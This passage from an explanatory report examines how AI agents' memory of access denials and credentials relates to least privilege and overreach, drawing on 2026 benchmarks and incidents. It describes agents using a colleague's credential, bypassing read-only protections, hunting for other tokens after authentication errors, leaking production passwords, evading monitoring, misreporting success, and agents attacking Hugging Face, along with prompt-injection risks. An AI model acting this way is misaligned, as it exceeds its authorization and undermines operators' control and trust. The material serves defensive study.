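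*Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) explains that a language model runs the same way on an ordinary server as in specially protected hardware, so any evidence about its surroundings has to reach it through the context window. The paper compares a sentence in the prompt claiming that the agent is in protected hardware with an attestation, a hardware-generated proof of the running program's integrity. An attestation is much harder to fake, but it can't show whether the session is a test, because hardware can't certify why somebody started a program.

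### Inference during ordinary work

Evidence from everyday tasks is more anecdotal. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes an OpenClaw agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, that had to submit an app to Apple's App Store. When the agent couldn't find the credentials the team had provided earlier, a team member suggested reusing them and dealing with the two-factor prompt. The agent searched its memory, found that an App Store API key was still at the hidden path where it expected one, and used the key to resume monitoring the submission without signing in.

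Nobody had asked this agent to map anything. It combined its memory with an expectation about where such a key would be, which saved it a step. But the inference was small, and a single episode doesn't show how often agents do this.

The agent in AISI's July test wasn't asked to investigate the two developers either, and it assembled a much more elaborate picture. But its task was to break into a simulated network, which normally involves gathering information about the target. An agent that fixes spelling mistakes in configuration files has much less reason to gather that kind of information.

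*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to everyday conditions. It examines whether models doing simulated work as research assistants can tell evaluation from deployment. But an agent could get that one judgment right without knowing anything about which services depend on each other.

Researchers could measure these inferences directly by giving agents a few weeks of ordinary tickets, with and without memory of earlier tool results, in a comparison like the one DeChant proposes. It would be hard to find out what the agents had inferred, because a question such as "which database does the import program read from?" would prompt an agent to make the connection on the spot, even if it had never done so while working. Researchers could instead read the agents' notes and reasoning and compare any claims about the infrastructure with the real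 configuration. They would have to count false links as well as correct ones, because an agent that linked every component to every other would find all the real dependencies.

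## Using remembered limits to stay within least privilege

The maintenance agent can stay within its authorization while using its system map to avoid calls that will fail, leave other programs their share of a quota, take a route its operators have approved, and ask for the one permission it lacks. A dated list of what each credential can do is enough for most of this, and the agent doesn't need to know whose home folder contains the import log. Operators can use similar records to find and remove permissions that the agent never uses.

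### Four uses in the invented example

Two weeks after the failed address correction, the agent receives a ticket to fix a phone number in the same customers table. Before it calls the database, it searches its notes for a denial with the same action, resource and credential. It finds the record of 3 March, which is for token A and isn't due for another check until April, so it skips the update and tells the person who raised the ticket why. If the credential had changed or the check were due, it would try the call once.

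A record of the denial may not prevent repeats, because agents sometimes retry a failed call while the refusal is still in their context window. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that checks each call against a written policy before the call reaches the tool. Five Qwen models worked on simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a phone company. When the agents learned only that a call had not run, they made 983 blocked calls for 620 distinct actions, so more than a third of the blocked calls were repeats. Explaining the violated rule reduced this to 719 blocked calls for 526 actions. *OdysseyArena* (2026) found that in 13 of 47 failed runs by Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the agent kept repeating invalid actions despite explicit negative feedback. The program around the model could prevent exact repeats more reliably by rejecting an identical call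 with the same credential until the next check is due.

The agent should also pace its requests to the code repository. Suppose the repository's documentation gives a quota of 100 requests per minute, the build system uses up to 60 of them, and the agent has to check 300 files at one request each. At full speed, the agent would exhaust the quota in the first minute and might stall the build. At 40 requests per minute, it would finish in seven and a half minutes and leave enough quota for the build system. The agent couldn't have worked out these figures from its earlier 429 response, which gave only a wait of 60 seconds. Without documentation or quota headers, it can slow down after each 429 and speed up gradually.

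Someone still has to correct the address. Suppose the company's instructions include a procedure for this, in which the agent saves a short script in a repository folder called `data-fixes`, and a colleague with authority over customer data reviews and runs it. The agent can follow this procedure with the permissions it has. It should remember where the procedure came from, since running the same script without the colleague's approval would get around the denial.

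*SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction in its instructions to a model that writes lessons from an agent's past tasks. If a safety mechanism blocked an action, the lesson must not recommend using another tool or channel to get around the block. If the action failed because of an ordinary fault, such as a timeout, the lesson may suggest another valid method. An agent can misjudge the cause, however, and *STT-Arena* (2026) describes one that mistook a regulatory restriction for a technical failure and followed the wrong recovery path.

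If the company has no such procedure, the agent can ask for permission, and its records help it keep the request narrow. It knows from the later customer lookup that it lacks only write permission, so it can message an administrator: "Please allow token A to update addresses in the customers table until this ticket is closed. It can already read the table." If it asked for "access to production", it might be given much broader access. Even a refusal would be useful, because the agent would learn what a responsible person wants, which it can't learn from a database error.

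### AC4A's four modes

Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, describe an access control framework that works out the missing permission automatically. Each permission pairs an action with a set of resources, and the resources form a hierarchy, so permission to read a calendar for June covers every day in June. For each action *a* that a call requires, the framework calculates what the agent still lacks. In simplified notation:

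$$\text{Remaining}_a = \text{Need}_a \setminus \text{Have}_a$$

AC4A allows a call only if the agent already has every permission the call needs. In one demonstration, an agent with permission to read the June calendar tries to read July and then to add an event on 29 June, and AC4A blocks both. A dashboard shows the user which permissions are missing. For the address correction, the agent needs to read and update the customers table and can already read it, so the dashboard would show only the update permission. The maintenance agent learned the same thing only after a week, from a chance lookup.

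AC4A treats denials as a normal part of an agent's work and offers four modes for handling them.

| Mode | What happens after a denial | Who decides on the permission |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | The agent asks the user for the missing permission and describes the denied access if it can | The user |
| Skip | The agent suggests a workaround that avoids the resource, or asks how to proceed | The user, if they want to grant anything at all |
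| Infer | A language model drafts the missing permission, and the agent waits for approval | The user, starting from the model's draft |
| YOLO ("you only live once") | A language model drafts and grants permissions, and the agent retries until the call succeeds | The language model |

Sharma and Grossman consider Ask or Skip the most secure choice when the user creates the permissions by hand. They call YOLO "not secure at all" beyond the log it keeps. They mainly worry that an attacker could manipulate the model that writes the permissions, for instance with a prompt injection. YOLO would be a poor safeguard even without an attacker, because a denial only starts a search for the permission that would remove it. If the maintenance agent asked for the list of invoices in this mode, it would probably get access to billing without anyone at the company having considered whether it should. Sharma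 and Grossman would use YOLO only where a log is enough protection, or in experiments measuring how often an agent could have continued without a person.

With Infer, a person is still in charge but checks a draft instead of deciding what to grant. If people approve these drafts as readily as Claude Code users approve actions (93% of the time), Infer may be less secure in practice than it looks in the table.

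Permissions in AC4A last until someone removes them, whichever mode created them. In Sharma and Grossman's example, a user grants write permission for a calendar date so that the agent can change one event, and the agent later uses it to delete another event on the same date. An agent that remembers such a grant would be right that the permission still works, but the user's authorization ended with the first task. Single-use permissions would reduce this risk, but AC4A doesn't have them. The paper demonstrates the framework on a game and a flight booking and doesn't measure how well each mode works.

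### SafeCoEvo's permission lessons

In SafeCoEvo, an agent works through a series of tasks, and a second model may revise the agent's safety guidance after each one. The second model receives the full record of the task and the benchmark's official verdict on whether the task succeeded and whether the outcome was safe. It can revise the agent's prompt, memories, skills and permission lessons, as well as how the agent interprets a "guard", another model that checks whether actions are safe.

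A permission lesson requires evidence from this feedback, typically that the agent sent, deleted or bought something the user didn't authorize, or mistook text in a tool result for the user's instructions. The lessons therefore concern authorization more than access denials. One example in the paper is to check, before any consequential action, that the user's original goal authorizes the target, recipient and content. In later tasks, the agent sees a lesson only if the system retrieves it as relevant.

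Cheng and colleagues forbid these lessons from containing exact tool names, entities or destinations, because a lesson tied to one task would be of little help with the next. The rule would also help keep system details secret, though they don't present that as a reason for it.

In a test on a stream of 1,024 tasks, 28.4% ended unsafely and 43.8% succeeded when the guidance and the guard were fixed. When the second model could revise the guidance after each task, 18.0% ended unsafely and 75.2% succeeded. Retraining the guard halfway through lowered the unsafe share further, to 14.0%, and left the success rate at about 76%.

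The results on 300 new tasks were mixed. In the 200 that involved attacks, revised guidance cut unsafe outcomes from 20% to zero and raised task success from 2% to 86.5%. In the other 100, the fixed version did better, with 17% unsafe outcomes and 73% task success, compared with 23% and 67% for the revised guidance. Six-point gaps on 100 tasks could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that the revised guidance helped there.

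None of these tests adds or removes only the permission lessons, so their contribution is unknown. The method also depends on a reliable verdict after every task, but the maintenance agent usually learns only that someone closed the ticket. That is weak evidence that it stayed within its authorization.

### Keeping the limit without the system detail

A rule about authorization can work without naming a particular system. "Delete only the records that the ticket covers" applies to both a staging database and an inbox. A fact about permissions is harder to generalise because it concerns a particular action, resource and credential. If the maintenance agent removes the names from its record of 3 March, it is left with either "some updates fail", which is too vague to be useful, or "never write to production", which is too broad.

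As a compromise, the tool could return a label such as "resource 7" in place of a host and table name, just as it returns "token A" in place of a key. The operators would keep the list of what the labels mean.

| Stored note | Can the agent use it to predict a denial? | What a thief learns |
|---|---|---|
| "On 3 March, token A could not update customers on `orders-db-prod-2`" | Yes, for that table and credential | The host, the table and the limit |
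| "On 3 March, token A could not update resource 7" | Yes, if later tool results use the same label | That the token has a limit on an unnamed resource |
| "Check that a ticket authorizes a change before making it" | No | Almost nothing |

Labels would also make it harder to connect traces by name, as the agent did with `order-import`. But they work only if the tool replaces the names everywhere, and an agent that edits configuration files needs to see the real names.

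Two features of existing systems would help a shortened lesson keep its limits. SafeCoEvo stores a fingerprint of the task records behind each lesson, so operators can find the evidence without the lesson's text having to include it. The lesson format in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* has a field for when the guidance applies and when it does not. The maintenance agent could use such a field to record that its lesson applies only to token A and only until someone changes that token's access.

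### Removing unused permissions with activity logs

Operators can also shrink an agent's permissions to match its work. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation* describes a tool that does this for users and roles on Amazon's cloud. An administrator chooses a period of up to 90 days, and the tool reads the activity logs for that period and drafts a policy containing the actions used. The administrator reviews the draft, adds or removes actions, and can limit them to particular resources. They then attach the new policy and remove the broader ones.

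If the invented company did something similar, three weeks of logs would show that the maintenance agent had deleted rows from only one table in staging. An administrator could then limit its delete permission to that table, so the agent couldn't empty the other team's table.

The main flaw is that a short log misses rare but necessary actions. A job that runs once a year has about a 25% chance of falling within a randomly chosen 90-day period (90/365), and about a 4% chance of falling within a two-week one. If the agent has ten such jobs spread over the year, a 90-day log will miss seven or eight on average. Nobody may notice until a job fails at the end of the financial year. AWS recommends the shortest possible period, but only because the tool then finishes sooner.

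The draft leaves out some actions no matter how long the period is. The tool doesn't identify individual "data events", such as those in Amazon's S3 file storage. It also omits the permission to pass a role to a service, because the logs don't track its use. The tool reviews denied actions as well as successful ones, so the administrator should check that the draft doesn't include something the old policy blocked on purpose.

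A log also can't show whether anyone wanted an action. If Emily's agent had run on such a system, its unauthorized deletions would have counted as use, and the draft policy might have kept its permission to delete. An administrator therefore has to compare the draft with the agent's assigned work. The agent's notes could help, because they may contain a dated record of a job from ten months ago and the ticket that required it.

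Removing permissions that an agent needs can make it fail at legitimate tasks. In a second experiment, Sankar and colleagues gave agents only read permissions. The success rate of direct prompt injections fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. Legitimate success stayed at about 75% in the telecoms tasks, which rarely required agents to change anything.

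### Task success with and without memory

Experiments that compare agents with and without memory mostly concern how to do a task, not what the agent may do. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison, using six models and a simple calendar, task list and mail service, each with two versions that differed in one detail. For example, priority 1 was the highest in one version of the task list and the lowest in the other. When the documentation didn't explain such details, agents without experience succeeded in 63% of tasks. Agents with experience of the current version succeeded in 100%, and those with experience of the other version in only 23%.

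Agents with experience looked up the documentation before their first change in at most 6% of runs, whether or not their experience was out of date. The services accepted outdated requests without an error, so nothing prompted the agents to reconsider. An agent that remembers a restriction that has since been lifted is in much the same position, because it gets no error message when an action becomes possible.

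In Wang and colleagues' tests, agents that retrieved raw records of earlier attempts did better than agents without memory in all nine combinations of model and environment. ExpeL, an older method that stores general lessons, did worse than no memory in three of the nine. With one model, ExpeL cut the success rate on simulated household tasks from 29.3% to 7.2%.

Memory may also reduce tool calls without improving results. *From Language to Action* (2026) found that episodic memory reduced the average number of tool calls made by agents that plan for robots, but its effect on task success was inconclusive. The paper suggests that some memories were wrong because the agents had labelled their own failures as successes. Xu and colleagues cite similar results from the ProEvolve test, in which records from earlier versions of an environment reduced tool calls but did not raise task success, and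 lowered it in several settings.

None of these experiments compared the number of access denials with and without a memory of earlier denials. Accurate notes would probably reduce repeated denials, but how much is unknown.

### Declared and inferred limits

An agent doesn't have to infer limits that its operators declare. Codex starts with a description of its sandbox, so it can know that the network is off before it tries to download anything. The maintenance agent would have to learn this from a failed download.

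Inferred limits are still useful where the declaration is wrong or, like the one in Codex, doesn't cover tools from elsewhere.

When an agent's declared permissions disagree with the limits it remembers from tool results, it needs to know what each is evidence of. If the declaration forbids an action that would succeed, the agent should obey the declaration, because it reflects what the operators want. If the declaration allows an action but the system denies it, the agent should report the mismatch. The case is harder when the agent remembers an old denial but the declaration now allows the action. If the declaration is newer, the agent should follow it and try the action, but it can tell which is newer only if both are dated.

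Agents may not follow the newer information even when they can see it. In Xu and colleagues' tests, one service renamed a field from `attendees` to `guests`, and the agent's tool definition listed the new name. Across changes of this kind, agents with outdated experience succeeded only 49% of the time. Announcing an update barely helped. Agents used documentation attached to the task message much more than documentation in the system prompt or tool description. If permissions work the same way, operators should put notice of a permission change next to the ticket it affects and also correct the old note.

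### The cost of excessive caution

Suppose an administrator gives token A write access to the customers table in April, but the agent's notes still contain "never write to production". Because of the note, the agent hands two tickets a week to a colleague, who spends 20 minutes on each. After six months, the colleague has spent about 17 hours on tickets the agent could have handled.

The activity logs would show only that the agent never uses the permission, so an administrator who relied on them might take it away again, which would make the note correct.

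A rough calculation can show when another attempt is worthwhile. Suppose a call takes one minute, a handover takes 20, and *p* is the probability that the system now allows the action. Trying first is quicker on average if:

$$1 + 20(1 - p) < 20$$

The agent should try again whenever *p*, the chance that its permissions have changed since the denial, is above 5%. If permissions have a 2% chance of changing each week, that means waiting about three weeks. If each denial also triggers an alert that takes security staff 15 minutes to investigate, *p* has to be above about 46%.

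This reasoning applies only when a ticket authorizes the action, because a successful attempt has real effects. Some systems offer a safer check that changes nothing. For example, PostgreSQL's `has_table_privilege` function reports whether an account may update a table, although separate rules for individual rows may still block the update.

Agents may also skip such checks when they have few actions to spare. Xu and colleagues cite a test by Nakayashiki in which agents inherited memories containing an outdated constraint. When the agents could use only two of their six actions for checking, they rarely looked at the source record, but when they could use four, they looked in 88.7% of cases. One remedy is to store the check in the note. When Xu and colleagues gave agents a hand-written history that included a checking step, the agents copied it, and most of the harm from outdated experience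 disappeared. The maintenance agent's note could therefore begin with "check whether token A can update customers", followed by the result from 3 March.

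## How remembered details lead to overreach

The maintenance agent's notes save it from pointless calls, but they can also give it a way around a restriction. Suppose that during an unrelated task, the agent saw the path of a settings file in a tool result and recorded it, though it had no use for it. The file contains the password that the company's online shop uses to write new orders to the production database. The same password also allows changes to the customers table. Later, the agent gets a ticket to correct a customer's phone number, and the database rejects its update.

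### From "this would work" to "I may do this"

The agent now knows that someone wants the phone number changed and that the shop's password would let it make the change. It could easily go on to use the password, but the ticket doesn't authorize every way of making the change. Nobody has allowed a maintenance agent to log in as the shop, and doing so would skip the colleague's review that the company requires for such corrections.

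If the agent can find other people's or programs' credentials, Kanchi's *P*, the set of actions that the system permits, is larger than its operators may realise. Let *K* be the set of credentials it can reach, and let *P* with the subscript *c* be what the system permits with credential *c*:

$$P = \bigcup_{c \in K} P_c$$

Remembering where to find the shop's password adds the shop's permissions to *P* and nothing to *D*, the actions that the agent's instructions assign.

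The denial makes the password relevant. If the agent is 95% sure that an update will work with its own token, a second credential can raise its chance of closing the ticket by at most five percentage points. Once the database has refused the update, the same credential might raise that chance from almost nothing to 90%. A failed write to production also resembles a note about a production password, so an agent that retrieves notes by similarity may see that note again without having looked for a way around the denial.

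An agent could ask, but models ask less often in the middle of a task than when they are judging a proposed action. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) showed ten models a series of proposed actions and let them choose between acting, asking for permission, asking for a missing fact and refusing. It then gave the models 48 of the same scenarios as tasks, with simulated tools and no proposed action to judge. All ten stopped to ask less often when they had to do the work, and one model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Three of the models followed explicit written rules almost perfectly in a separate test, so a general inability to follow rules doesn't explain the drop. A more likely explanation is that an agent choosing its own next call has to notice for itself that there is something to ask about.

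The wording of the request also affects overreach. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on harmless requests, such as tidying a folder that also contains the only copy of some production passwords. When the prompt stated what the agent was allowed to touch, Claude Code never went beyond it. Without that statement, it overreached in 17.1% of runs of the same scenarios.

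### Four causes of dangerous action

Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action: overeagerness, honest mistakes, injected instructions and misalignment. A note about the shop's password could contribute to any of them.

An overeager agent understands what the user wants and takes more initiative than the user would approve. In an example based on Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other API tokens without asking for permission. An agent with a note of where a token was stored could skip the search. That would make it harder to catch, because it would need to read only one file instead of a conspicuous series of them. Anthropic's auto mode has a rule against scanning for usable tokens, but it lets ordinary file reads through without review,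 so it would probably have to stop the agent when the agent tried to use the token.

The incident might not have happened if the note had also recorded whose token it was and what it was for. The OpenClaw agent's reuse of a stored App Store key would look similar in a log, but its team had provided credentials for that job.

Honest mistakes happen when an agent misjudges what its action will affect, for example by treating a shared resource as a test copy. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent queried the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although that job could have belonged to someone else. If the agent had started the user's job itself and recorded the identifier, it wouldn't have needed to guess. But a stale record could be worse than none. If the agent had recorded only the job's name, and a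 colleague had since reused that name, it would try to cancel the colleague's job with more confidence and less reason to check. Similarly, the maintenance agent could follow its shortened note, "delete old data in staging", and empty the other team's table.

An agent may act on an injected instruction weeks after reading it, and its memory can also supply details that the outsider who planted the instruction doesn't know. A planted request to change a customer's record achieves little if the agent has no access, but it is more dangerous if the agent remembers which file holds the shop's password, even though the outsider has never heard of that file.

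However, ordinary pressures may cause more overreach than attacks do. Zhang and colleagues, who wrote the example of Emily's inbox, compared 87 matched pairs of tasks and found that agents exceeded their authorization in 17.6% of runs with a malicious injection and 23.5% of runs with an ordinary pressure. One ordinary pressure in their benchmark is a proper procedure that takes more steps than an unauthorized shortcut. The maintenance agent faces this same pressure after the denial.

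DeChant warns that memory could help a misaligned agent evade safety audits. Before the summer of 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had not seen misalignment in practice. In July 2026, according to METR's outside review, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another shared findings about their environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, partly because of a false belief about how a test would score them.

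In all four cases, the company's log would contain the same login with the shop's password. The login can be blocked without knowing why the agent attempted it, which is one reason Anthropic recommends blocking whatever the cause. The cause does matter when improving the agent's notes, because a record of who owns the password and why would help an overeager or mistaken agent to stop, but a misaligned agent might find it useful.

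### Two incidents reported by NordLayer

In November 2026, NordLayer, which sells security products, reported two incidents that its own monitoring product had found. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* describes them.

In the first, a quality assurance engineer asked an AI coding assistant to examine proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to an access token in a configuration file. The file also contained production passwords and credentials for the company's human resources and business intelligence systems. Over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file in 10 separate sessions, sending its contents to an external AI service each time. When a fresh copy of the project lacked the file, the assistant retrieved all of the computer's environment variables and exposed more passwords. It then acknowledged the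 leak and recommended replacing the credentials.

The assistant didn't need to remember where the token was, because the project's instructions gave the location every time. A note from the first session that the file also contained production passwords would have been more useful. With that warning, the assistant could have read only the line it needed in later sessions and avoided nine of the ten exposures. Keeping the token in a separate file would have prevented all ten, without relying on the assistant to follow its own note.

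In the second incident, an employee wanted an assistant to retrieve information from Confluence, the company's documentation platform, but the official connection appeared to block access. The employee asked whether an API token might provide another way in, and the assistant confirmed that it did. The employee's suggestion wasn't necessarily authorization, because the company may have restricted the connection on purpose. The assistant could have recommended asking whoever set up the connection.

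If the assistant had then saved a note such as "use an API token for Confluence", it might have done the same in later tasks without anyone suggesting it. TechRadar doesn't report that this happened.

NordLayer has a commercial interest in stories like these, and two incidents can't show how often agents do such things. But the accounts are specific enough to be useful examples.

### Remembering a route and forgetting a warning

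Vakaris Noreika, a cybersecurity expert at NordLayer, told TechRadar that agents don't retain rules between sessions. That is too broad, since many agents now keep notes files, but it fits the assistant that read the same passwords ten times. The Confluence case shows the opposite risk, that an agent will remember a workaround and reuse it when it shouldn't. The maintenance agent could have either problem, or both.

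| | It remembers that the shop's password is off limits | It has no such warning |
|---|---|---|
| **It remembers where the password is** | It can obey the warning or knowingly ignore it | It can use the password at once, with no recorded reason not to |
| **It doesn't remember where the password is** | It can report the denial, with a reason not to search | It may report the denial, or search and find the password again |

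The danger is greatest when an agent remembers a location but forgets the warning about it. An ordinary summary could easily keep a path, which helps with the next task, and drop a warning, which mostly gets in the way. The studies of compaction described earlier found that summaries lose most of the limits that users place on how a task should proceed. Without those limits, the agent's prompt is much like the one Qu and colleagues used after removing the statement of scope, although they didn't test summaries.

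If the agent never needs the password, deleting the password's location from memory is safer than relying on a warning about its use. If the agent does need to know about a credential, the location and the restriction on its use should be in the same entry, such as "the shop's database password is in this file, for the shop software only", because a system that stores them separately may retrieve one without the other.

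### What agents do after a denial

Several benchmarks from 2026 measure whether agents stop, ask or carry on when something blocks them. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut off 100 real sessions between programmers and Claude Code partway through. The model under test (Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra or DeepSeek V4 Pro) then acted as the coding agent, while another language model wrote the user's messages and the tool results. They used real openings to make it harder for the tested model to recognise the test.

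In one scenario, the agent tries to submit its work, but the system rejects its credential, and a named colleague's valid credential is in a nearby file. In another, the agent needs to edit a file that turns out to be read-only. A rerun of the second scenario added a project rule that agents must not edit read-only files or change those files' permissions.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tests coding agents on small software projects built around a simulated service. In some projects, the service refuses the approved request with a 403, and the documentation describes an older route, marked "do not use", that would complete the job. In others, the agent's token has expired or is otherwise invalid for the job, and a file the task doesn't require contains a much more powerful one. A third set contains a planted instruction. The agents were Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode (running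 a DeepSeek model), all with their permission prompts switched off. In most runs, a gate in front of the service blocked and logged forbidden requests.

| Test | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lim and Neo, rejected credential | Runs in which the agent used the colleague's credential | 1 to 6 in 100, depending on the model |
| Lim and Neo, read-only file | Runs in which the agent bypassed the protection | 87 to 94 in 100 |
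| Lim and Neo, read-only file with a written rule | The same | 0, 0 and 13 in 100 |
| Dhuri, with the gate | Runs in which the agent attempted a forbidden request | 5 in 90, all blocked |
| Dhuri, without the gate | Runs in which a forbidden request reached the service | 7 in 45, of which the service itself refused 3 |

The agent rarely used the colleague's credential, partly because in some runs it never ran a command that would have revealed it. If that was true of two thirds of the runs, for instance, six uses in 100 runs would mean that the agent used the credential in 18% of the runs where it had the opportunity. An agent that already remembers where the credential is always has the opportunity, so memory could raise the rate of misuse without making the agent any more willing to misuse it.

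An agent's own caution can fail to prevent overreach. In one DeepSeek run, the model reasoned that switching to the colleague's account might be risky, then switched anyway and submitted the work in her name. When the simulated user objected and asked whether the model could undo this, it used her account again.

The very high figures for the read-only file are harder to interpret, because files sometimes become read-only by accident and an agent might reasonably think it is repairing a fault. The written rule removes most of that ambiguity. With the rule in place, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped bypassing the protection entirely, but Kimi K3 still bypassed it in 13 runs. In one, it called the rule a hard constraint and concluded that it needed to "work around it". Even without the rule, some runs look like more than a repair. GPT-5.6 Terra correctly recognised one protection as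 deliberate, then removed it without consulting the user, as though this were routine maintenance.

These results come from simulated systems, and a DeepSeek model both wrote the tool results and judged the runs. A human reviewer checked a sample of 20 judgments from the two scenarios, was able to decide 18 of them, and agreed with the model on all 18.

Agents in Dhuri's study rarely attempted anything forbidden, and OpenCode made all five attempts behind the gate. The result probably differs from that of the read-only file partly because a route marked "do not use" is hard to misunderstand. The study is small, with one run for each combination of agent, project and instructions. A mistake in Dhuri's script also gave the runs without the gate a different instruction file, so comparing the two rates doesn't isolate the gate's effect.

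A denial may also just make an agent try again. *Permission Denied* (2026) reports that 675 of 2,051 trials under a strict security policy had at least one denial. Trials that hit the block on outside network access averaged 10.5 denials each, compared with 1.4 for those that hit a limit on privileges. These counts measure persistence more than overreach, since an agent that retries the same download ten times may not be trying to get around the block.

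*ScopeBench* (Caldwell and Harley, 2026) is a stricter test for agents that do security work. Its 30 tasks can be completed only by going outside the scope stated in the instructions. Each task also has a version with no stated scope, which shows whether the agent is able to complete it. Comparing the two versions distinguishes agents that respect a limit from those that couldn't have broken it, which isn't possible from a count of violations alone.

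Agents seem to overreach less often when they consult the user. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, where the system doesn't block unauthorized actions, agents overreached in 14.0% of runs in which they consulted the user before finishing and in 21.6% of the others. This is only an association. In 214 of the 313 runs that contained both a question and an unauthorized action, the agent asked its first question after its first unauthorized action, too late to prevent it.

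The program that runs the model can also encourage it to ask before continuing. Qu and colleagues found overreach in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs with OpenHands, which does this, and in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs with three more permissive programs. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the program.

Evidence from real use shows lower rates of more serious behaviour. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 coding sessions and found severe evasion of monitoring and severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% each. Some of these agents merged changes into a project's main code without authorization. These figures are not comparable with those from the benchmarks because few of the sessions were designed to tempt the agent.

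### The missing comparison with and without memory

None of these benchmarks compares the same agents with and without memory of earlier tool results, so they don't measure how much memory itself contributes to overreach. Zhang and colleagues come closest, because two of the 14 pressures in their tasks can arise from earlier work: an old instruction that still seems to apply, and information from another session that the agent uses instead of checking the current one. But they don't report separate rates for these pressures. Their runs last only about five minutes, and they note that failures which develop over repeated sessions may not appear.

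Researchers could test this directly by giving agents the same denied task with no notes, with a note of another credential's location, or with the same note plus a warning not to use the credential. Comparing the first two conditions would show how much the location increases misuse, and the third would show how much of that increase the warning removes. If the rate of misuse rose from 5% to 10%, researchers would need about 430 runs in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

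Until someone does this, the case that memory increases overreach rests on the argument about opportunity and on incidents in which agents found credentials by other means. The claim is plausible, but the effect could be anything from trivial to large. Memory could also reduce overreach overall if agents mostly used it to recall warnings and approved procedures.

### Whether enforced permissions are enough

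One response is that an agent's knowledge of exactly where a restriction is and how it works does no harm if the system enforces the right permissions and every unauthorized action fails. This argument applies to all four of Anthropic's causes, and it doesn't require anyone to work out what the agent was trying to do. In Dhuri's study, the gate stopped all 11 forbidden requests, which came from five runs.

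*Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes a system designed to bring permissions much closer to authorization. It works out which operations the user's task implies, down to details such as the recipient and amount of a bank transfer, and aims to block everything else. When it blocks an operation, a dialog lets the user allow it anyway. This leaves some decisions to people, who approve nearly everything in Claude Code, so the dialogs would have to be rare enough for users to read them.

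The argument for enforcement also depends on permissions matching what people have authorized, but they are often broader, as they were in Emily's inbox. If Kanchi is right about roles and tasks, such broad permissions are normal on shared systems.

Some authorizations are also hard to express as permissions. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) describes a research group whose coding agent works on a fluid simulation program. The compiler has to read some files containing the group's own scientific models, but the group doesn't want the agent to read them, because their contents would then enter a transcript that leaves the machine. The container, the permission rules and the sandbox can't distinguish the compiler's reads from the agent's. The group can state the rule exactly in written instructions, but those don't enforce it.

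Permission settings can also fail to do what users expect. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reports a test in which Claude created an email draft without approval, although the user had set drafts to require it. In another product, Claude Cowork, a task kept its permission to delete files after the user started a new task, contrary to the on-screen warning. An agent that took either remembered permission as evidence of the user's consent would be wrong, even though the system had allowed the action.

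Credentials that an agent finds are also a problem, because enforcement usually checks whether a key is valid, not who is using it. Dhuri's gate blocked forbidden addresses but had no rule about whose token an agent used. Without the project's rules file, OpenCode found an access token in the repository and used it in all five runs of one scenario, and the requests reached the service. With the rules file, the token reached the service in none of five runs. Five runs are too few to credit the file with the change, but they show that a gate can work as designed and still let through something its author didn't list.

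Enforcement is therefore a strong defence against the actions it covers, and the agent's knowledge is mostly harmless there. The agent may still be able to pass on what it knows, a risk that AISI raised after the OpenClaw experiment.

The agent's knowledge and behavior still matter for the remaining actions. Operators can reduce the number of these actions by checking every credential an agent can reach, not just the one they gave it. At the invented company, an administrator who looked only at token A would conclude that the maintenance agent can't change customer records. One who also noticed that the agent can read the shop's settings file would move the password elsewhere, and the path in the agent's notes would no longer lead to it. The agent could still delete the other team's table in staging with its own token.

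## How much an access denial should tell the agent

The people who run a system decide what it blocks and what its denial messages contain. When the production database rejected the address correction, it could have returned "request failed", "permission denied" or an explanation such as "token A has read-only access to production". With the explanation, the agent could have asked for write permission the same day instead of waiting for the later customer lookup. But an explanation also reveals part of the access rules to the agent and to anyone who later gets hold of its notes.

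### The trade-off in bits

Information theory offers a way to measure this disclosure. If all the possibilities are equally likely at first and a message simply rules some of them out, it conveys:

$$\text{bits} = \log_2 \frac{\text{possibilities before}}{\text{possibilities after}}$$

Suppose the agent has no earlier evidence about production and considers the four nested access levels (none, read, write and delete) equally likely. A plain denial of a write rules out write and delete. Two levels remain, so the denial conveys log₂(4/2) = 1 bit. A message that access is read-only leaves only read, so it conveys log₂(4/1) = 2 bits.

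A generic failure message doesn't rule out any of the four access levels, because a fault could have caused the failure. The information disclosed is the original 2 bits of uncertainty minus the uncertainty that remains, which is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over the four levels, where *p* is each level's probability after the failure. If a permitted write fails 5% of the time, the probabilities after "request failed" are about 48% each for no access and read access, and about 2% each for write and delete access.

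| Message after the blocked write | Levels still possible | Bits conveyed |
|---|---|---|
| "Request failed" | All four, but write and delete are unlikely | 0.72 |
| "Permission denied" | None or read | 1 |
| "Access to production is read-only" | Read | 2 |

If permitted writes failed 20% of the time, the generic message would convey only 0.35 bits. A generic message therefore hides a rule well only on a system where permitted writes also fail often.

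The number of bits a denial reveals doesn't measure how much harm it could do. The 2 bits about production are harmless at most companies, which could have stated the limit in the agent's prompt anyway, but a single bit could do damage if it confirmed that a bank was investigating a particular customer. The calculation also leaves out any names in the message, such as a role or a host, which could be more sensitive than the rule.

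### Repeated plain denials

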